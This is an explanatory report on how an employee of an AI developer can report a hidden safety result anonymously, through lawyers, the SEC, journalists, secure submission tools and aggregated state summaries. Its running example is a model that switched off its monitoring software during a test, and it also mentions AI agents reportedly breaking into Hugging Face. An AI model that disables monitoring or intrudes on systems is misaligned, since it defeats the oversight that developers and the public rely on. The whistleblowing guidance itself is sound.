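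1. The engineer fills in Form TCR, the SEC's form for tips, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
2. The lawyer verifies her identity, checks the form and gets her binding consent to hand it over if the SEC suspects her of lying.
3. The lawyer files the information. Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program* explains that the section for the reporter's details stays blank and the lawyer's details go in the next one.
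4. The lawyer keeps the signed form. If SEC staff ask for it because they think she knowingly made false statements, the lawyer must deliver it within seven calendar days.
5. SEC staff send any questions to the lawyer, who puts them to the engineer and passes back her answers.
6. If the case brings in more than $1 million in penalties and repayments, the SEC publishes a notice, and she has 90 days to claim a reward. She must put her name on the claim, and the SEC must verify it before paying.

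A reporter who never claims the reward can stay anonymous to the SEC for good, unless its staff suspect her of lying. The IRS's reward programme, however, does not accept anonymous reports, according to Zuckerman Law.

The engineer could also send the SEC an unsigned tip herself, but she would then normally have 30 days to file again through a lawyer or lose her claim to a reward. Using a lawyer from the start also leaves a dated form in the lawyer's files, which helps prove that she made the report if she loses her job.

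Few tips lead to a reward. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, some 12,000 of them from just two people. The agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. Excluding the tips from those two senders, that is roughly one award for every 300 tips, but this is only a rough guide because cases take years and many awards concern older tips. The annual report does not separate anonymous tips from named ones. For the following year, Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) gives 65 awards worth more than $158 million.

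The reward can also conflict with the reporter's anonymity. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, and the percentage can rise if the information is especially significant or the reporter helps staff find key witnesses and documents. It can fall if she waits too long, as it did in eight cases in 2025. Lawyers in these cases often work for a share of the award, so they gain from a detailed, prompt report. The engineer might be safer reporting later and with less detail, so she should agree with her lawyer at the outset whether anonymity or the award takes priority.

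### What lawyer-client privilege covers

Lawyer-client privilege lets the engineer and her lawyer refuse to tell a court what they said to each other in confidence when she was seeking legal advice. In the United States it usually covers a first consultation, even if she never hires that lawyer.

Attorney-client privilege protects a reporter's conversation with her lawyer, but not the facts they discuss. If the company's lawyers question her under oath, she can refuse to describe what she told her lawyer, but she can't use the privilege to avoid saying what she saw in a results file. Sending the file to her lawyer doesn't make it privileged either.

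The engineer's name is less secure than what she tells her lawyer. American courts do not normally treat a client's identity as privileged, though they sometimes make an exception if the name would reveal the confidential matter. In Baird v. Koerner (1960), a lawyer sent the tax authorities a cheque for clients who believed they had underpaid, and a federal appeals court upheld the lawyer's refusal to name them. The engineer's lawyer could argue that naming her would similarly reveal what she had confided, but later courts have read the exception narrowly, so the argument might fail.

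Lawyers also owe their clients a professional duty of confidentiality, which covers the client's name even when no court is involved. A court order overrides this duty. Most US states also allow a lawyer to disclose confidential information to prevent someone's death or serious injury, so an engineer who reports such a danger should ask beforehand what her lawyer would do.

The engineer could also lose the privilege through her own actions. It does not cover advice on how to commit a crime, such as stealing a copy of the model. She may waive it if she forwards her lawyer's email to the analyst. A court might also refuse to apply it to messages she sent from a work account if her employer had warned staff that it monitors those accounts. Confiding in one of the company's own lawyers is especially risky, because they represent the company. Any privilege would belong to the company, which could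 use what she said.

### When is an AI safety problem the SEC's business?

The SEC enforces only securities law, so the engineer's lawyer would have to show that the company misled investors about something a reasonable investor would consider important. The missing test might qualify if the company had told investors that it publishes every serious safety result, or if the behaviour could force it to withdraw a product it depends on for revenue.

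Such claims may become easier to make as AI developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed for stock market listings in June 2026, as Grinstein (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. A company that goes public has to describe its risks in a prospectus, which anyone can compare with what the company knew. But a lawyer should quote only the published version. OpenAI first filed confidentially, and a letter quoting an unpublished draft would point to the executives, lawyers and bankers who had seen it.

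#### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI staff filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's employment contracts. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The law firm, which represents the reporters, also alleged that the agreements made staff give up rewards Congress had intended for whistleblowers, and that clauses against criticising the company made no exception for reports to the SEC.

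*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) says only that the firm acted for "one or more employees or former employees", which conceals even how many clients it had. This wording could also help someone who has to report twice, because the company could not be sure that the same person made both reports.

The firm filed the complaint in June and sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July. A copy of the letter went to Congress, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* drew on a copy from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the office said whistleblowers had provided the letter. The whistleblowers' names stayed private when the letter became public.

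The complaint's effect is unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had cancelled its non-disparagement terms in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The complaint came later, so it cannot have caused that change. Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. On 1 August Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since the start of 2023. No answer appears to be public, and the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements.

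The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The complaint may have had more effect in Congress, since *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, cites the senator's letter to OpenAI as part of the background to his bill.

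The case shows that a lawyer can keep clients' names out of a very public dispute. But these clients were harder to identify than the engineer because they were complaining about standard contracts, and anyone who had received one could have been the source.

### Nonprofits and journalists

A lawyer is not always the best person to approach first, for example if the engineer does not yet know whether the test result is serious, or if she wants the public to hear about it. The table compares her main options under US law.

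| Intermediary | What it learns | Can a court make it disclose? | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Her name, her evidence and her history at the company | The conversations rarely, her name sometimes | The lawyer puts the reward ahead of her anonymity |
| AIWI's advice service | Her question, but not necessarily her name | It may have to produce messages, but cannot produce a name it never had | An expert recognises the company or project from the question |
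| The Signals Network | Usually her name, because it gives practical help | Probably, except for what a lawyer's privilege covers | Payments and appointments leave records |
| A journalist | Usually her name and evidence | It depends on the state and the type of court | The journalist's questions to the company reveal what she knew |

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a service called Third Opinion for people at AI developers who are unsure whether something is wrong. They send a question without confidential details, and AIWI puts it to independent experts and passes back the answers. The engineer could ask whether a competent tester would discard a run because the model had switched off its monitoring software. If the experts gave her a good reason to discard it, she might not need to report at all, which would protect her better than any secure channel. If they were alarmed,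 she could report with more confidence.

But AI safety is a small field, and an expert might have friends at the company or have heard a rumour about the same test. AIWI also has no general legal privilege. A lawyer who needs technical help is sometimes better off hiring the expert directly. In United States v. Kovel (1961), a federal appeals court held that privilege could cover an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs, and an AI expert in the same role might get similar protection.

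The Signals Network, a nonprofit, helps whistleblowers find lawyers, psychological support and, if necessary, somewhere safe to stay. This help matters most to someone whose employer has already identified her or soon will. She may still want to speak to a lawyer before she tells the Signals Network much, so that privilege covers her first full account.

A journalist can reach people a regulator will not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI developers alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. A source inside the company can break that control by talking to a journalist, but the law only partly protects the source's anonymity. In Branzburg v. Hayes (1972), the US Supreme Court refused to give journalists a constitutional right to withhold their sources from a grand jury. California and many other states have shield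 laws that protect journalists who refuse to name a source, but these laws do not bind federal criminal investigations.

A journalist who keeps a source's name secret can still expose the source by checking the story, as happened to Reality Winner. The engineer can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which details the journalist may repeat to the company. If her lawyer approaches the journalist instead, the journalist never learns her name but has to trust the lawyer's word that she is who she claims to be.

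### What an intermediary can do about the content

A lawyer may be most useful before the letter is sent. The engineer's lawyer could go through the draft with her and ask who knew each fact, who had already complained about it, and what the company's logs would show about her. A regulator that receives an unsigned letter cannot ask her these questions.

The lawyer can then make the first letter more general. It can describe the type of test and the rough period but leave out the run number and the project lead's remark, since SEC staff can phone the lawyer if they need more. If they ask for those details, the lawyer can first ask how they plan to use them.

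Sometimes the lawyer can find a wider group who knew the same fact. Suppose the engineer remembers that the project lead once showed a slide about the monitoring test to 40 employees, including all six people on the project. The letter could then draw only on the slide, giving its rounded figure instead of the exact one in the results file. With the weights from the earlier example, and a weight of 1 for each of the 34 additional people, the engineer's share of the suspicion falls from 69 to 32 percent. Those 34 people were already in the anonymity set because they knew about the test, but the rounded figure makes the company's investigators more likely to remember them.

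Public evidence would be better still. If outside researchers can make the released model switch off its monitoring software, the lawyer can point the regulator to their work, and the regulator can ask the company about it without mentioning an insider. But their work would not show that the company knew about the problem and left it out. The engineer could also lose her reward, since the SEC pays only for information that comes from a person's own knowledge or analysis.

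Waiting to report can also help protect the engineer's anonymity. Before the company publishes its safety report, only people who have seen the draft know that the test is missing. After publication, anyone who knows about the test can notice the gap, so raising it would no longer suggest that she had seen the draft. But by then the company may have released the model, and the delay could leave the public exposed to the danger she wanted to report.

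If the list still comes to six people, and two of them have already complained, the lawyer should tell her that her employer will probably suspect her whatever the letter says. She might then report under her own name, so that the company could not plausibly deny knowing who she was. She might instead wait until more colleagues learn about the test, or leave her report with a service that holds it until someone else makes a matching one. Sending the letter through a nonprofit and a journalist as well would hide her identity from more of the people who handle it, but the project lead would still have only six people to suspect.

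## What do secure submission tools hide, and what do they leave exposed?

A secure submission tool lets a reporter send a message or file over the internet without showing where it came from. News organisations run SecureDrop, while companies, newsrooms and human rights groups can use GlobaLeaks. CoverDrop is part of the Guardian's news app. AdLeaks and Riposte are research designs, and the EU's AI Office has its own reporting site.

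| Tool | What it hides | From whom | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | The sender's network address | The news organisation and anyone watching its servers | Tor works, the sender's computer has no spyware, and the news organisation protects its sources |
| GlobaLeaks | The content of the report, and the sender's address if she uses Tor | Outsiders; with Tor, the recipient too | The same conditions, plus trustworthy administrators |
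| AdLeaks | The fact that anyone is sending a report | Someone who can watch all internet traffic | Many websites carry its adverts, and the sender can get the software unnoticed |
| CoverDrop | The fact that an app user is writing to a journalist | Someone who can watch all internet traffic | The phone has no spyware, and the newspaper is honest |
| Riposte | Which participant wrote which message | Network observers, other users and each single server | No two of its three servers cooperate, and many honest people take part |
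| AI Office tool | The content of the report, and the reporter's name if she withholds it | Outsiders; for the name, officials too | The encryption works, and officials protect any identifying details |

### How a message travels

The programmer Aaron Swartz developed the first version of SecureDrop in 2012, and a US nonprofit, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, now maintains it. If the engineer used it to contact a newspaper, her message would travel in four steps:

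1. She opens the newspaper's SecureDrop site in the Tor Browser. The site works only through Tor, so the newspaper's server never receives her network address.
2. The site gives her a random code name. She writes a message or uploads a file, which the server encrypts and stores.
3. A journalist downloads the encrypted file and opens it in an environment with no internet connection.
4. The journalist leaves a reply on the server, and she returns with her code name to read it. The journalist sees a different code name, according to the Tor Project's *Tor at the Heart*, and so cannot give her login away.

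A newspaper's SecureDrop server does not record a source's IP address or browser, and it keeps the time of only her latest message. The server is on the newspaper's own premises, so anyone who wants its data has to send the legal order to the newspaper, which can challenge it. An email company, by contrast, might secretly hand a customer's records to investigators.

The server is also the weak point. According to SecureDrop's threat model, the server handles each submission in readable form and may keep a readable copy in memory for up to 24 hours. An attacker who controlled the server during that time could read the engineer's letter. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement that encrypts messages all the way from the source to the journalist, so that newspapers could safely rent servers from a cloud company. The foundation planned to start integrating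 it in 2026.

GlobaLeaks works similarly but uses a 16-digit receipt instead of a code name. According to GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol*, each report has its own key, which the software encrypts separately for each person allowed to read the report. An organisation can also turn on "key escrow", which lets an administrator recover reports when a recipient forgets a password, but that administrator could then read them too. If the engineer's company ran the platform, she would want to know who had this access and whether they answered to the project lead's managers.

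GlobaLeaks also accepts reports through ordinary browsers, which are easier to use but reveal more. GlobaLeaks acknowledges that an observer can tell from traffic patterns, without breaking the encryption, whether a visitor is a reporter, a recipient or an administrator.

### When the tool itself attracts attention

Tor use can be visible on a local network, and this has helped investigators identify someone. On 16 December 2013, a Harvard student who wanted to avoid a final exam emailed bomb threats to the university using Tor and a temporary email service. The emails showed that the sender had used Tor but did not reveal his name. According to an FBI agent's affidavit, Harvard found that the student had connected to Tor over its wireless network in the hours before the threats arrived. He confessed when the FBI questioned him.

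Investigators could find a suspect without breaking Tor because, despite its huge number of users around the world, they only needed to look at people who had used it at Harvard that morning. The affidavit does not give the size of that group. Using Tor did not prove guilt, since another student could have been using it for an unrelated reason, and the case would have been weaker without the confession.

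The engineer would be easier to find because her employer already has a list of six names. Suppose she used Tor on the office network on the evening she wrote to the regulator, and the investigator thinks this multiplies her odds of being the reporter by ten. With the weights from the earlier example, her share of the suspicion would rise from 69 to 96 percent. According to SecureDrop's threat model, a powerful investigator could also check who has been reading about SecureDrop. She could avoid leaving either record by keeping her research and her report off the company's network and devices.

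### Hiding a report in other people's traffic

Using a submission tool attracts less attention if thousands of people's devices send messages through it all the time, whether or not their owners have anything to report. Security researchers call the messages that contain no report cover traffic.

In *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms*, Roth, Güldenring and colleagues (2013) proposed AdLeaks, which uses online adverts to generate cover traffic that hides a reporter's submission. Each advert contains a small program that encrypts the number zero and sends the result to AdLeaks. A reporter installs a modified browser, which sends an encrypted piece of her document instead. The encryption is randomised, so an observer cannot tell an encrypted zero from an encrypted piece of a document.

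AdLeaks then has to find a few real pieces among an enormous number of zeros. It uses a form of encryption, written E here, in which multiplying encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. If m is a piece of a document, then:

E(0) × E(0) × E(m) = E(0 + 0 + m) = E(m)

Servers can therefore merge many messages into one before anyone decrypts them. If two real pieces land in the same batch, both are lost, so the reporter's software adds redundancy. With the coding method Roth and colleagues give as an example, any 110 or so pieces will rebuild a 100-piece document with 99.9 percent probability.

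Roth and colleagues calculated that AdLeaks would reach 10 percent of internet users overnight if Wikipedia carried its script. But a reporter would have to obtain the modified browser, and downloading it could reveal what she was planning. Roth's team suggested putting the browser on the free discs that then came with magazines, so that many people would own a copy without asking for one.

CoverDrop avoids this difficulty by using an app that people already have. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues argued in 2020 that a newspaper that wants sources to use special software should build it into every copy of its app. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Guardian did so in April 2025. The Guardian was the first news organisation to adopt CoverDrop, according to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers helped to develop it.

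Every copy of the app regularly sends the Guardian a short encrypted message, which is almost always a dummy. When a reader writes to a journalist, the real message replaces the next dummy and has the same length. A server at the newspaper discards the dummies, shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch, adding new dummies so that every batch is the same size. Each journalist's software downloads the whole batch and tries its key on every message, but the key opens only those meant for that journalist. Replies travel back the same way.

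The app also creates an encrypted file of a fixed size on every reader's phone. Someone who seizes the engineer's phone would find the file but could not tell from it whether she had ever written to a journalist. This protection fails if spyware is recording her screen, or if someone copies the file on two occasions and compares the copies.

CoverDrop is only for making first contact. A message holds a little over 800 characters, and readers cannot attach documents. Hugenroth and colleagues interviewed five Guardian journalists and editors, who explained that a source rarely stays anonymous to the journalist for long, because the journalist has to check the source's claims. The engineer would probably have to show the journalist that she worked on the project. CoverDrop would still hide from her employer that she had contacted a journalist, and having a news app on her phone is much less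 suspicious than using Tor at the office.

### A public noticeboard with millions of users

Riposte, the messaging system built for very large groups, works like a public noticeboard. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues first explain the principle with a toy version that has two servers and a board of single digits that all start at 0.

Suppose the engineer wants to put a 1 in the third of four slots. Her computer picks a random string, such as 0110, and sends it to server A. It then flips the third digit and sends 0100 to server B. Each string looks random on its own, so neither server can tell which slot she chose.

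Each server combines all users' strings using XOR, which gives 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they match. At the end of the period, the servers combine their results. The random digits cancel out because both servers received them, leaving a 1 in the third slot and no sign of who put it there.

If the server operators secretly compared her two strings, they would see that she had written in the third slot. The system Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues designed therefore needs operators who will not cooperate against users. Its fastest version has three servers and fails if any two operators collude. A slower version protects users as long as one operator is honest.

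Riposte's large groups cause delay, as its 32-hour trial showed. On a board with room for 2.3 million short messages, the servers could handle only 1.4 submissions a second, so a million would take more than eight days unless the operators added machines. That might be acceptable for a letter about a missing test but would be far too slow for a conversation.

Riposte also does not hide who took part. People who only want to read can send empty messages to make the group larger, but if hardly anyone at the engineer's company did this, her participation could draw suspicion.

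### Could a reporter manage without trusted servers?

Whichever tool she uses, the engineer has to trust a newspaper, a regulator or the operators of several servers. In *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (2022), Agrikola, Couteau and Maier ask whether such trust is unavoidable. They imagine a public conversation in which everyone can see who wrote each message. One participant hides a secret in her messages. Anyone can extract it from the whole conversation, but nobody can tell who put it there. The other participants just chat and need not know about the secret.

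Agrikola and colleagues proved that no such method can both deliver the secret almost every time and hide the sender almost perfectly. One of their examples shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose the secret is a yes or a no. The sender states it, and another person gives a random answer. The reader accepts the answer if the two match and guesses if they differ, and so is right three times in four. An observer who already knows the secret can identify the sender whenever the answers differ and has to guess when they match, and so is also right three times in four.

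Longer conversations do not solve the problem. The observer can replace one person's last message with random noise and check whether the secret can still be recovered. This makes recovery harder if the message came from the sender, but has no effect if it was small talk. The proof repeats a more careful version of this test, working backward through the conversation.

Agrikola and colleagues did find a method that offers partial anonymity against observers with strictly limited computing power. It relies on an idealised way of scrambling a program, and they describe their work as purely theoretical. Quach, Tyner and Wichs then showed in *Lower Bounds on Anonymous Whistleblowing* (2023) that no method can offer meaningful anonymity without such a limit on the observer. The engineer therefore can't substitute clever wording in the company's chat system for a channel that hides who is writing.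 These results do not apply to Tor, CoverDrop or Riposte, which all use servers that users trust at least in part.

### The EU AI Office's tool

Reporters who use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, have to trust a public authority. The Commission promises "the highest level" of confidentiality through certified encryption, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. As of August 2026, the tool was the only one of the AI Office's three reporting routes that did not require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

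According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the engineer's company planned to release its model in two weeks, she might not know by then whether the AI Office had acted.

People outside the EU can also use the tool, but AIWI warns that a California-based employee would not get the EU's protection against retaliation. The encryption hides what a reporter writes, but it would not stop an employer's network from recording a visit to the site. The Commission does not appear to have published any usage figures, so it is unclear how many people have used it or whether an employer has identified any of them.

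*Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski et al., 2026) proposes a system to help recipients tell insiders from strangers. People first establish that they are entitled to report, then write under a pseudonym tied to that status. This could make the engineer's letter more credible without giving the regulator her name. But proof that the letter's author belonged to the project would also confirm that the company was right to suspect the six.

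### Hidden data in files

Files often contain information that isn't visible on the page. A text document may contain the name of the last person who saved it, the times of edits, old comments and deleted sentences. A photograph may record where and when someone took it, and with which device. If the engineer sent the draft safety report through SecureDrop, Tor would hide her IP address, but the journalist would receive an exact copy of the file, possibly with her name in it.

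Removing this data before sending the file would solve that problem, but it could destroy evidence. The editing history might show who deleted the paragraph about the monitoring test, and when. GlobaLeaks, which keeps the data as evidence, advises recipients to print a document before sharing it with outsiders, so that they pass on only what is visible. The reporter then depends on the recipient remembering to do this.

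Cleaning a file leaves its visible content unchanged, so if the company gave each person a slightly different draft, the wording would still identify the engineer's copy. Cleaning also has no effect on the company's record of who opened the original. It may also come too late, because some documents contain code that contacts a server when someone opens them. Roth and colleagues warn that a reporter could expose herself just by opening such a file at home. If the regulator has the power to demand the draft from the company, the engineer can describe it instead of sending it.

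### A million users and six suspects

Even if Riposte works as intended and the engineer posts her letter among millions of other users, the company can start with the six people who knew about the test. If it can also find out which of them used Riposte that day, it can rule out the others.

Small groups like hers are common. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues looked at cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises whistleblowers. In most of them, only a few people had known the information, and sometimes just one had. They concluded that anonymity technology would not help much in such cases. CoverDrop's designers also acknowledge, in Light Blue Touchpaper's *CoverDrop*, that the group who could have leaked a story is "often quite small".

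A good tool can still keep the company from getting more evidence. Reality Winner's emails to the news outlet set her apart from the other people who had printed the document. If the engineer leaves no such trace, her share of the suspicion stays at 69 percent. No submission tool can reduce that share, because it comes from the question she asked at the meeting and the file she opened that evening.

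## Can delay, batching and minimum counts hide a single report?

The engineer is under suspicion partly because she opened the results file shortly before the regulator heard about the missing test. No submission tool can hide that timing, but the regulator can make it less revealing by waiting before it acts. It can also raise several reports at once, or set a minimum count, which means doing nothing until enough reports or people support a concern. All three methods suit surveys and statistics better than a single fact that six people know.

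### What delay and batching hide

Delay weakens the link in time between an event at work and a report. In the earlier example, the engineer's visit to the file made her four times as likely a suspect and helped bring her share of the suspicion to 69 percent. Suppose the regulator waits six months before writing to the company, and all five of her colleagues open the file for their own work in that time. The visit no longer sets her apart, so her share falls to 36 percent and the effective set size rises from 2.8 to about 4.4. The remaining suspicion comes from her question at the meeting, which the project lead may remember for years.

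The length of the delay has to vary. If the regulator always wrote 90 days after a report, the company could count back 90 days and search the logs around that date. Waiting also achieves little if what the reporter did was unusual and the company keeps its records. PwC could still trace Antoine Deltour's bulk copying nineteen months later. If the regulator's letter mentions a paragraph that disappeared from a draft on a particular day, the company knows where to start looking, however late the letter arrives.

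Batching mixes several reports so that an observer can't match any of them to one person's actions. The regulator could send the company one letter a quarter with 20 questions, some prompted by reports and others by routine checks. The company would not know which questions, if any, came from employees. But the question about the monitoring test would still point to the same six people.

Batching hides a report only if the batch contains others. A regulator that writes to the company on fixed dates may have only one report to raise in a given quarter. It could wait until it has ten, but if the company had loyal staff send in nine harmless reports, it would know that the tenth came from somebody else. Computer security researchers call this an n − 1 attack.

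### Minimum counts in surveys and health statistics

Staff surveys commonly use minimum counts, which vary. Gallup's *Are there times when I won’t receive a report* gives a default of four responses, and Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds* gives a default of five for its survey software. The NHS Staff Survey's *Guidance for Organisations 2026* (2026) sets a minimum of ten for England's National Health Service. Health statistics follow similar rules. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) forbids researchers using US Medicare data from publishing any count from 1 to 10, and ATHN, a US network for research on bleeding and clotting disorders, hides counts of five or fewer.

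| Data | Smallest number shown | Further rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup staff surveys | 4 responses | Administrators can raise the minimum |
| Viva Glint staff surveys | 5 responses by default | Employers can lower the minimum to 3 |
| NHS Staff Survey | 10 responses | Employers should not try to reconstruct hidden results |
| US Medicare data | 11, though zero is allowed | Readers must not be able to derive a hidden count from other figures |
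| ATHN patient data | 6 | The publisher may hide larger counts to protect a small one |

Gallup and ATHN give confidentiality as their reason for setting minimum counts. The NHS survey gives a further reason, that results from small groups are unreliable, but this matters much less for a safety report. A hospital can't learn much from the average of three answers, but a regulator may need only one engineer's account of one test if it can then obtain the results file.

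A minimum count also applies only to the results that managers normally see. If an employer using Viva Glint approves the export of raw responses, a limited number of people there can see identifiable answers, according to Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy*. In the NHS survey, outside contractors and the survey's coordinators hold the individual responses and must never give them to the employer. Before mentioning a missing test in a staff survey, an engineer should find out who can see the raw data.

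### How subtraction defeats a minimum

Suppose an AI developer publishes no survey results for groups of fewer than ten people. Of the twelve staff in its testing division, seven say they have seen a manager withhold a test result. Another table covers only the eleven who work in London, and six of them say so. Both groups are large enough to publish, but anyone who subtracts six from seven learns that the twelfth employee, who works in Paris, said yes. Publishing percentages would not help, because 58 percent of twelve people can only be seven, and 55 percent of eleven can only be six.

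The two totals can also come from different dates. If the engineer is on leave during the next survey and her colleagues all answer as before, the change in the total reveals what she said the first time.

The usual defence is to hide a second number. ATHN gives an example table of 1,000 patients sorted by type of health insurance. The table omits the small number covered by the Indian Health Service, but a reader could recover it by subtracting all the other groups from 1,000. ATHN therefore hides the number in state programmes too, so the reader learns only that the two groups total 20 patients. A reader who knows the rule for hiding small numbers can still work out that one group has at most five patients and the other at least 15.

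Survey software can do this automatically. When Viva Glint hides one group's score, it also hides the next smallest group's, so that nobody can work out the first "using simple math", according to Microsoft's *Understanding Viva Glint confidentiality*. Culture Amp's *confidentiality protections in reporting* describes a similar rule. Culture Amp also removes some responses from the results of managers who have many staff below them but only a few who answer to them directly.

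These defences work less well against someone who took part in the survey and can subtract their own answer. According to Scottish Government figures for a survey of health and social care staff, 61 percent of teams with two or fewer people received a report on their team. If such a report gives an average score, each member of a two-person team can double it and subtract their own score to find their colleague's. Teams of four received a report only if all four members answered, which happened in 41 percent of those teams.

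If everyone in a group gives the same answer, the total reveals each person's answer without any subtraction. If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of saying that managers withhold results, all five members of a group will say so 59 percent of the time. Raising the minimum to ten only cuts this to 35 percent. A minimum count therefore protects staff least where almost everyone has seen the problem. A count of zero can reveal just as much, because if none of the twelve testers agrees that managers report bad results honestly, their manager knows how all twelve answered.

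### How long would the reporter wait?

Suppose a regulator won't act on a concern until it has five reports, and reports arrive at random, about once every two months. The first report has to wait for four more, which takes eight months on average and has about a 15 percent chance of taking more than a year. In general, if the minimum is k reports and the average gap between them is t, the first report waits (k − 1) × t on average.

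California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents much sooner. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

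These deadlines apply to companies, not regulators or employees, but they are a useful standard for judging a delay. If reports arrive on average once every two months, the chance that four more arrive within 15 days of the first is about 1 in 7,500. If the regulator needed only two reports, the second would arrive within 15 days 22 percent of the time.

If only three people know a fact, they can't produce five independent reports of it. Six people could, but only if at least four of the engineer's five colleagues also reported. If each had a 30 percent chance of doing so independently, the chance of getting at least four would be about 3 percent. An escrow that waits for only one matching report would improve her chances, but she would still depend on someone else coming forward.

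Even reaching the minimum might not protect her. If the company learned that five of the six had reported, the average chance that any one of them was a reporter would be about 83 percent. With five reports from a department of 200, it would be only 2.5 percent. A regulator that wants to protect reporters should therefore count the people who could have known the fact, as well as the reports it has received.

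### California's annual summaries

SB 53 also requires a kind of batching. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that group probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety.

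The engineer's report would probably fall under the Attorney General's summary. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. Her company's model switched off the software in a test, but leaving the result out of the safety report could still break the law, because large developers must summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and must not make materially misleading statements about that risk.

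Her protection depends on which office summarises her report. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. The Office of Emergency Services must protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but its instructions do not mention the person who reported. Members of the public can also report incidents to it through a portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as confidential. Neither office needs a minimum number of reports before it can include a case.

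Both offices may also pass individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law lists risks they must consider first, and an employee's confidentiality is not among them. Other California law does require the Attorney General to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

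#### Too few companies to hide among

An aggregated summary protects people only if it covers enough cases. LawAI found that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known developers that SB 53 covered, and only OpenAI counted as large. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had expected other major developers to cross the law's computing threshold soon, so the number of covered developers has probably grown.

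Incidents may also be scarce. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If they are, a developer can easily subtract its own reports from the state's total. Suppose only one developer reports any incidents in a year, and it reports three. If the state's summary counts four, the developer's managers will know that somebody else reported the fourth.

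The number of incidents could rise, which would make each one harder to pick out. In November 2026, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). But if several states summarised the same incident differently, a company could combine the details.

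Adding more companies would not solve the engineer's main problem, though. Even if a summary did not name her employer, the project lead would recognise a mention of the missing monitoring test.

### When colleagues recognise the case

Hospitals and airlines face the same difficulty when they share anonymised accounts of mistakes so that others can learn from them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removes names and makes other details less exact before publishing a report. Its public database gives the month instead of the day, and a six-hour period instead of the time. This protects the reporter well from strangers, but if only two aircraft of a certain type fly from a small airfield, the pilots there may recognise the incident immediately and remember who was on board.

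In a small hospital department, an account of events can identify people even without names. Outram's review of West Suffolk Hospital calls the accused consultant Dr C, but close colleagues could recognise her from its description of her sick leave and disciplinary case. Lermen and colleagues' AI agent could identify some of the scientists in edited interviews without the knowledge a colleague would have.

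There is little documentation of how often colleagues recognise anonymised cases, partly because those who do have little reason to tell the people who run the reporting system. The NHS survey restricts written comments because of this risk. Contractors must remove names and other identifying information. They may sort comments by department only if there are at least nine, and must ensure that nobody can trace a comment to a group of fewer than ten staff. A similar rule would keep every comment from the engineer's project out of a team-level report.

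### Which facts can wait?

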